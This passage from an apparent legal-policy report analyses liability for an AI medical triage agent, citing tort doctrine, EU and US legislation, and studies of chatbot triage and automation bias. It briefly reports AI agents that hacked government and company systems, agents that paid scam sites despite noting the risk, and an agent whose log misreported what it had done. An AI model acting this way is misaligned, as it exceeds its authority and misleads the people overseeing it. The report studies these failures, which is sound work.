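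The consumer-expectations test makes an obvious miss easier to prove. In California, jurors can apply it without expert help if they know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. They know that crushing chest pain is urgent, even if they don't know how software should weigh dizziness against a mild headache. If the test doesn't fit, a claimant there can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many experts dislike the consumer-expectations test for complex products, and the latest *Restatement* no longer treats it as an independent test for design.

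The remaining kind of defect is a failure to warn, which requires that a warning would have changed what happened. Warning a frightened patient that the agent sometimes misses heart attacks might not have helped him much, but warning the clinic could have led it to switch on the referral rule. If the clinic already knew, or never read the warnings it received, the claim would probably fail for lack of causation.

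### Whether an app is a product

None of this helps the man if the agent isn't a product. Vladeck notes that American courts have generally treated computer code as a service, and disputes about faulty software have usually been contract cases between a buyer and a supplier. That began to change as software in vehicles and machines injured people who hadn't bought it.

Chagal-Feferkorn, in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, doubts that products liability should cover every system that counts as a product. She considers whether the aims of products liability, such as promoting safety, apply to a given system, and rejects autonomy as the dividing line. She also separates a system's work into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, because a machine may take over only some of these.

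Her doubt is partly about the word "defect". Software that replaces professional judgement works with probabilities, and some patients will get worse however good it is, so a bad outcome isn't proof of a defect. This makes it very hard to show that a defect caused the agent's 25 less obvious misses, but not the textbook ones, which required little judgement.

A Florida case tested whether software is a product. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, became attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's argument that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be subject to strict products liability.

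On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the products liability claims. The court distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, so the chatbots' remarks about sex and suicide could not themselves be defects. But the mother also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from design choices like these, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of them.

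The court in *Garcia* relied partly on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where a pedestrian claimed the app had distracted a driver. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) links *Garcia* to earlier rulings about addictive social media, in which judges also looked at how the platforms worked. The mother's negligence claim survived too, because the companies had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

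*Garcia* settled after this preliminary ruling, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The man with chest pain would do better to base his claim on the missing referral rule, a design choice that made the bad advice possible, than on the advice itself. The developer could argue that "Wait until tomorrow" is information and not a product. He would probably have to bring this claim against the developer, since American courts usually treat clinics and hospitals as providers of a service, not sellers of the devices they use.

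### The EU's new rules on software

The EU has settled much of this by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It treats AI developers as manufacturers but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an older triage agent stays under the previous rules, at least until someone substantially modifies it.

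A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after release. A product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later, so the man couldn't win just by showing that a rival agent misses fewer warning signs.

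The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

| If the claimant shows that | Then |
| --- | --- |
| The claim is plausible | The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results |
| The developer failed to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules | The court presumes a defect |
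| An "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage | The court presumes a defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes causation |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever is likely |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about an obvious malfunction could greatly help the man with chest pain. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, and a triage agent's advice to ignore a textbook heart attack seems comparable.

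The developer's best answer may be that advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a painful skin reaction. The court held under the old directive that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The argument looks weaker for the triage agent, since working out the right advice is what the software is for.

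Some considerations from negligence law remain in the directive. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may remove this defence. That defence wouldn't excuse the textbook misses, because a simple test would have revealed them. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a company whose payment agent sent money to a fraudster could not claim under it.

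In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing for negligence. It kept fault as the basis of liability but would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient will therefore have a fairly easy claim against the developer of a new triage agent, but will have to rely on ordinary national law to sue the clinic, unless the clinic modified the agent enough to count as its manufacturer.

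### Proposals in Congress

The US Senate discussed AI liability after companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into government websites and other firms' systems. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said that anyone who recklessly makes one should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, also reported that Hawley wanted product-liability standards for developers.

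His bill would instead make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the next day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill and that it covers hacking, so it would not help a patient who got bad medical advice. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further at the hearing, urging Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

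Senate negotiators had earlier discussed a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is a fault standard that an official could check before any harm occurs. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the override covered state compensation laws, the man with chest pain could end up worse off.

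House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is unclear whether a patient who talks to a clinic's agent would count as a third party. Rhode Island's first bill had the same ambiguity.

### One rule or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey oppose any single rule for AI. They think treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it immunity would usually be unworkable. Depending on the use and the type of harm, they would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme. They also think scholars exaggerate the problem of being unable to see inside a model. A court can judge a defendant's conduct or a product's design by an objective standard without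 knowing how the software reached its answer.

The main obstacle they see is that tort law has moved over centuries from many special rules towards one general standard of care, and their scheme would partly reverse that. It would also let both sides argue over which rule applies. The clinic's agent is software that a developer sells, a service that patients use, and a substitute for a nurse, so the man could spend a year in court before that question was settled.

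Smart and colleagues accept that strict liability may be the best approach in some settings, but they think courts, legislators and industry would find a fault-based approach more attractive if fault were easier to identify. They would look for failures to test a system or to explain its limits to its users. A triage developer would be at fault if it failed to test its system or to explain the system's limits.

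The worry about discouraging useful systems has some force. If the developer or the clinic had to pay for every miss, the agent would cost $2.6 million per 1,000 emergencies even with the referral rule, compared with about $1.3 million for the nurses' careless misses. This gap would remain even if firms could plan for a predictable cost, as Vladeck argues they can. It arises because strict liability would apply to the agent's misses and negligence to the nurses', a mismatch that Abbott objects to. A rule limited to defects would make the gap much smaller.

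### What the patients would recover

Negligence and strict liability mostly lead to the same result for the man with crushing chest pain, but they differ more for a caller whose symptoms most nurses would also have missed.

| Regime | Who would pay | Crushing chest pain | Symptoms most nurses would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vladeck | Developer, perhaps with its suppliers | Wins, probably under ordinary products liability | Wins only if the court treats the advice as a malfunction |
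| Tilley | Clinic | Wins | Wins if the use of the agent caused the harm |
| US products liability | Developer | Probably wins if the agent is a product | Loses unless a better design was worth its cost |
| EU directive | Developer | Probably wins, with help from the presumptions | Probably loses |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Nobody | Not covered | Not covered |
| Abraham and Sharkey | Depends on the rule for triage | Probably wins under any of the rules | Wins only under strict liability |

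Even when liability does not depend on fault, deciding causation still requires a comparison with the nurse. Under Tilley's rule, the clinic could argue that a nurse would have given the same bad advice, so replacing her made no difference. That argument would fail for 14 of the 15 textbook callers. It could succeed for many of the other 25, and the court would still need expert evidence about what a competent nurse would have noticed.

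## Whether one obvious miss proves negligence when the average record is good

The clinic can accurately say that its agent misses 40 of every 1,000 emergencies, while nurses miss 60. The man with crushing chest pain can reply, also accurately, that 15 of the agent's misses are textbook cases and that nurses miss only 1 of those. Wherever liability depends on fault, a court has to decide how much weight to give a good average when the complaint is about a single call.

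### Care for one caller and safety for all of them

The man argues that a defendant owes care to each person it might injure. The agent helps callers whose vaguer symptoms a nurse would have missed, but that doesn't cancel his claim, just as a surgeon's success with other patients doesn't cancel the claim of a patient left with a swab inside. Abbott wants the law to encourage safe automation, but he accepts that accident victims have "a right to demand careful conduct" however well somebody designed the computer.

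The clinic argues that condemning the safer system leads to more deaths. Abbott imagines two vehicles that each travel 10 billion miles. One is driven by a person who causes a death every 100 million miles, and the other by a computer that is ten times safer. Together they kill 110 people. Making the computer another ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the human driver with the existing computer would reduce it to 20. On these figures, a rule that discouraged firms from using the computer until it was nearly perfect would do far more harm than the computer's remaining mistakes.

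The triage figures support this argument less well, because the agent is only a third better than nurses.

| Arrangement | Misses at both clinics together |
| --- | --- |
| Nurses at one clinic, the agent at the other | 100 |
| The same, but the agent passes textbook callers to a nurse | 86 |
| The agent at both clinics | 80 |
| The agent at both clinics, passing textbook callers to a nurse | 52 |

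Replacing the nurses with the agent prevents 20 misses and adding the referral rule prevents 14, and the clinic can do both. The good average is therefore a strong answer to a claim that the clinic should never have used an agent, but it doesn't explain why the clinic left out the rule.

Abbott's example of self-driving cars that hit more white cars but fewer cars overall raises the same conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers would hit 100 cars, including 20 white ones, and self-driving cars would hit 60, including 30 white ones. The self-driving cars would hit 40 fewer cars overall but 10 more white ones. Abbott would accept that tradeoff if the crashes were equally harmful.

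Under Abbott's rule, a good average doesn't excuse hitting a white car, because the court still judges the individual crash. Suppliers therefore still have a reason to fix the weakness. Diamantis's rule would let a good average excuse the crash.

A patient who knew only the totals would sensibly choose the agent, but once he had crushing chest pain, he would choose a nurse. Callers with such pain describe it on the phone, so the clinic can identify them and has little reason to treat them according to the average.

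### What a jury may infer from the miss alone

The man could also invoke *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") if mistakes like the agent's rarely happen without negligence. Vladeck's proposal is based on this rule. The classic case is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window in Liverpool and hit a passer-by. He couldn't show what anyone had done wrong, but the court let his claim succeed because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully.

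Courts traditionally also require that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm and that the claimant didn't contribute to it. In most American states the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to.

The man did nothing to cause the bad advice, but the clinic and the developer shared control of the agent. He could cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court let the patient use the rule against several doctors and nurses, although he couldn't say which of them had hurt him. But many courts have been reluctant to extend that decision.

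It is harder to show that the agent's mistake rarely happens without negligence. If a nurse hears a man describe crushing chest pain and tells him to wait until tomorrow, her advice is the careless act, and the jury has little to infer. If a court looks only at the care people took, software can't be careless, so the jury has to infer that somebody was careless months earlier. But even a carefully built agent sometimes gives bad advice, because it works from statistical patterns and nobody can test every way a patient might describe a pain.

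The inference from one obvious miss to negligence depends on how often careful developers' agents make the same mistake. Suppose there are 100 triage agents, 20 from careless developers and 80 from careful ones, and each handles 1,000 emergencies. The careless developers' agents miss 15 textbook cases each, or 300 in total.

| Textbook misses by each careful developer's agent | Their total | Chance that a given textbook miss came from a careless developer |
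| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 160 | 300 ÷ 460 = 65% |
| 10 | 800 | 300 ÷ 1,100 = 27% |

A jury could reasonably infer carelessness in the first case but not in the second. Without such figures for real triage agents, a judge would have to rely on experts' impressions. So the rule does not fit well for now, except under the view that compares the agent directly with a nurse, which already treats the bad advice as the breach.

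### What the developer knew or could cheaply have found out

The man hardly needs the inference if the developer saw the agent miss textbook heart attacks in testing and sold it unchanged. His case is nearly as strong if the developer didn't know about the problem but a cheap test would have revealed it, because he can argue that a careful firm would have run the test.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of online fraud, suggests how cheap such a test can be. It rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave AI agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Every site displayed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over information. Agents based on six models went ahead anyway in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the tasks. When a task involved a suspicious payment, the agents made it 28% of the time, but when it involved giving away passwords,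 card details or access to a digital wallet, they did so only 2% of the time.

But when the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that its technology couldn't detect these scams, since the developer could have tested that by asking the same question. It doesn't prove that the agents recognised the danger while carrying out the task, because their instructions were different then.

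The remedy was also easy to apply. In tests on three of the models, a one-sentence warning to check for scams before paying reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points. It also lowered the agents' task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points, and a court should include that loss in B, the burden of the precaution.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a similar test by a company that sells password managers. Eight models each worked through 30 office scenarios three times, with traps such as a fake shop and a fake login page hidden in ordinary email. The models had 287 critical failures, including typing real passwords into an attacker's site. When 1Password added about 1,200 words of general security advice to the models' instructions, the total fell to 10. The company wrote both the advice and the test, so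 the advice may work less well against real fraudsters. But a developer who had read these results and gave its payment agent no such advice would struggle to defend that choice.

1Password tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 and published its results in February 2026. *ScamWorld*, published that November, found the same problem in newer models, though several were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same sites, so their figures don't show how many of these scams a competent bookkeeper would have caught.

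To prove what happened in his own case, a claimant needs the log of the interaction and the developer's test records. *Acting with AI* treats the log as the main evidence because a court can use it to find the step at which the agent left the task its user had authorised. The test records should show what the developer tested, on which version, what it found and who was told. Together, the log and test records show whether the developer had already seen the type of mistake made on the call.

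The log has to be detailed to be useful. Wu and colleagues found that in 220 of the 492 tasks where a site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. In one case, it questioned a deposit to a private owner, then paid it. In 164 of those 220 tasks, the concern appeared only in the agent's written reasoning. In about three quarters of these cases, then, a company that kept only the responses and actions would have lost the evidence that the agent had noticed the risk.

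A log like that would look bad to a jury, much like the fraud score that nobody read in *Patco*. But it is weaker evidence than a nurse's note saying "possible heart attack", because a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its decision. The log is mainly useful for showing that the information was available to act on.

### Whether AI misses what people miss

The triage agent's figures assume that AI fails on cases people find easy. Tests of real health chatbots support that assumption only in part.

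*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product, which launched in January 2026, on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

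That 52% comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the product missed none. The clinic's agent has almost the opposite pattern, since it does well overall but badly on textbook cases.

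One of ChatGPT Health's errors was very unlike a person's. In a test case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood tests to the same story, the banner never appeared, although no competent nurse would think that a normal thyroid result made him safer.

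Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original multiple-choice format, the models rated the four emergencies too low in 17% of responses. All of these errors involved the version of the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer with one letter, the rate was 21%.

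The prose answers weren't as bad as the 50% figure makes them look. All the answers that scored too low still told the patient to be seen that day, and often to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse. A lawyer could choose a test format that produced a convenient miss rate, so a court would need to know how closely the test resembled the agent's real calls.

The two groups also disagree about whether the asthma case was obvious. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay sending such a patient to hospital. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't share that view of a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If competent doctors disagree about the case, missing it may still be a mistake, but not an obvious one.

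Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, dealt with this problem by asking 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of their 112 invented cases. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, always by one level. When at least three quarters of the clinicians had called a case an emergency, the chatbots missed 35 of 430 (8.1%). This second figure is close to a miss rate for obvious cases, although a court would probably require more agreement than three quarters.

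In their explanations for the 23 misses, the chatbots often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but apparently gave a lower rating because some standard marker, such as active suicidal intent, was missing. They reported high confidence every time. Overall they were cautious, and 763 of their 786 errors were ratings that were too urgent.

A November 2026 study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, covers somewhat newer model versions and separates the high-risk cases from the rest.

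| Study | Models | Emergency or high-risk responses | Rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 64, from 4 descriptions | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The same 4 descriptions | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Fifteen, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 415 | 5.5% |
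| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 50 for each model | 8%, 16% and 22% |

None of these studies includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

AI models do sometimes miss the same kinds of things people miss. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for a similar effect in AI using 64 written radiology cases, each with a nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked for everything significant, four models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported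 that finding in only 8% of cases and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

In a case like that, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the instruction. If the triage agent's developer had told it to concentrate on booking appointments, the missed heart attack would partly result from that choice. Shin also found that a simple separate check, which asked an open question, recovered every omitted finding in a trial of 24 cases.

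The cancers that people miss on mammograms seem to be more conspicuous than the ones AI misses. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, studied 15 cancers that a commercial AI system missed but human readers caught, and 11 that the readers missed but the AI caught. The median size was 21 mm for the cancers people missed and 9 mm for those the AI missed. When 14 radiologists looked at all the cancers again, 26% of their ratings for the human-missed cancers were "very visible", compared with 17% for the AI-missed ones.

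But van Winkel and colleagues counted a cancer as missed by people if even one earlier reader had missed it. So the study doesn't show that the AI caught cancers most radiologists would have overlooked, or that it missed any that nearly all of them would have caught.

A small 2026 pilot, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, compares errors case by case. Of ten cancers, the AI did badly on two and most readers got the same four wrong, with one cancer in both groups. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.8 cases, so there is no sign that the AI and the readers found the same cancers difficult. About 63% of readers caught the other cancer that the AI missed, so the AI made a mistake, but hardly an obvious one.

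The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that AI systems generally miss the obvious, so a court shouldn't assume that missing textbook emergencies is normal for them. If other health products catch these emergencies as reliably as ChatGPT Health did, a triage agent that misses 15 per 1,000 looks badly made.

### Copies that make the same mistake

A clinic's nurses differ in their training, habits and tiredness. If each independently had a 1 in 15 chance of missing the man's heart attack, and he called twice and reached a different nurse each time, the chance that both would miss it would be 1 in 225. If he called the agent again, he would reach the same model with the same instructions.

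Every copy of a model uses the same numbers, fixed in training, to turn its input into an answer. Developers usually allow some randomness in the model's choice of words, but this seldom changes the decision. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent chatbots the same messages three times, and the consistency of the ratings was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Older software also repeats its mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test in which different people entered the same past cases into a symptom checker. Overall accuracy was 91%, but the checker underestimated the urgency of two cases in all seven attempts. Both involved children who were unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be signs of diabetes.

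Different models can also miss the same warning sign. In Meller's account, all eight models forwarded meeting notes containing passwords every time they ran without the security advice. In one patient case in *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models all missed the same subtle sign of an old infection. Switching to another supplier's model may therefore protect a clinic less than asking a second nurse would.

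The repetition matters more as more clinics use the agent. Suppose 500 clinics each receive 200 emergencies a year, or 100,000 in total. The agent would miss 1,500 textbook cases a year, compared with 100 for nurses. The developer might have an excuse for the first few. But once it had heard about them, it would know that leaving the agent unchanged would lead to more. It could also fix every copy with one update, whereas retraining one careless nurse doesn't improve the others.

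An expert could also play the man's call to the same version of the agent 100 times to help show whether reasonable testing would have caught the error. If the agent gave the wrong advice 95 times, the developer would almost certainly have found the fault by trying a similar call once. If it gave the wrong advice only once, a tester would have needed about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the developer could fairly say that reasonable testing might not have caught it. Some errors fall in between, such as ChatGPT Health's rating of the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, which was too low in 5 of the case's 16 versions.

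However, the expert needs access to the old version. In August 2026 Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat trials that had failed in March, but they couldn't repeat six because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used. A lawsuit takes much longer than five months, so the man's lawyer should ask the court early to order the developer to preserve the version that answered his call.

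### Counting the obvious cases separately

Published miss rates are hard to use in a dispute like this. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, the tools underestimated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of patients, depending on the study. The studies didn't all define the error in the same way. In one with a rate of 11%, none of the 14 errors involved life-threatening symptoms, so a tool with a higher miss rate could still be safer for a man with chest pain.

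Some researchers already break down their error totals by seriousness. In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4.7% of all cases too low but 8% of the high-risk ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025) grades an AI system's errors on CT scans by clinical importance, and only 20 of 377 were major. But a serious case isn't always obvious. A small aneurysm, for example, can be deadly and very hard to see.

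Reporting miss rates for obvious cases separately would settle most of the factual dispute. A developer or public body could ask nurses what they would advise on recorded emergency calls, with each nurse working separately and without knowing the outcome. A call would count as obvious if at least 95% of the nurses would send help. The developer would then report how often its agent missed those calls and how often nurses missed similar calls in ordinary work.

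The panel has to be fairly large. If all six nurses on a panel would send help, the share of all nurses who would do so could still be as low as 61%. About 60 nurses would all have to agree for us to be reasonably sure that the share is above 95%. Weilnhammer and colleagues had between five and eight ratings for each case.

The test also needs many different calls. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one. An agent that gets five out of five right could still miss as many as 45% of emergencies. If it caught 300 obvious emergencies out of 300, its miss rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1%, the nurses' rate in the clinic's figures, would take about 3,000 obvious emergencies with no misses.

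If the agent's miss rate on obvious calls turned out to be close to the nurses' rate, one obvious miss would be weak evidence that the developer had been careless. If the agent's rate were fifteen times as high and the developer knew this before the man called, the man would have little need for *res ipsa loquitur*. A developer that had the recordings but never separated out the obvious calls would have to explain why it looked only at the average.

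## Whether a human reviewer can be expected to catch the miss

The clinic could have a nurse check the agent's advice, and several of the standards assume that somebody does. *Acting with AI* would require an agent to get approval before a risky act, and Ocean Bank lost in *Patco* partly because nobody reviewed the payments its software had flagged. But a check protects patients only if the nurse notices what the agent missed, and if she doesn't, the clinic and the developer can blame her.

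### Who gets the blame now

Courts have had little sympathy for lawyers who file AI-written work without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and another signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but said the rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases after Avianca said it couldn't find them.

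The High Court in London took the same approach in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim, though she denied using AI to find them. In a second claim heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases they cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, as must lawyers who rely on someone else's research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes.

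The mistakes have continued. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after the lawyer relied on fictitious citations in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

These cases are about lawyers' duties to the court, so they don't establish what a careless reviewer owes an injured person. They also involve an easy check, since anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists.

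Watching a self-driving car is much harder. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the system failed to classify Herzberg correctly while Vasquez was streaming a television show. Federal investigators found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. They mainly blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent its drivers from becoming complacent.

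In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Htin calls her a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failures. The term fits the criminal case, but Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. A civil jury can also divide the blame, as the *Benavides* jury did between Tesla and the driver.

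### What reviewers miss in experiments

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they could have seen it was wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by asking 36 people who knew at least basic Python to supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

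Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed an error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A clinic would therefore learn very little by asking its reviewer whether she was sure. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

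Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and a participant believed this, although the cart contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

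Flawed AI recommendations can mislead doctors too, even those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed cases with a language model's recommendations. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%.

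An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

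Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a 2025 experiment with nine readers in which the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal with or without it.

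*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier research. Many of the studies that showed automation bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other studies that used such experts found only weak evidence of bias. So a triage nurse would probably do better than the programmers did, especially with a textbook heart attack. But it would be unwise to assume that she would catch nearly all such heart attacks, as she would if she took the calls herself.

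### Why attention fades

The more often a system is right, the less reason a reviewer has to look closely. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* shows this with a simple task in which people searched for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around supposed targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside.

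Errors by the triage agent would be far rarer than in any of these experiments. Suppose the clinic takes 10,000 calls a year, about 40 per working day, and 200 of them (2%) are true emergencies. The chance that a given call contains a miss is

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250

and the chance that it contains a textbook miss is

0.02 × 0.015 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300

A nurse who checked every call would come across a missed emergency only about once every six weeks, and a textbook case about once every four months.

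In the coding experiment, even a short run of success seemed to make participants less likely to fix errors. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they did an error-free task in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a reviewer who goes 3,300 calls between textbook misses would get almost no benefit from having caught the last one.

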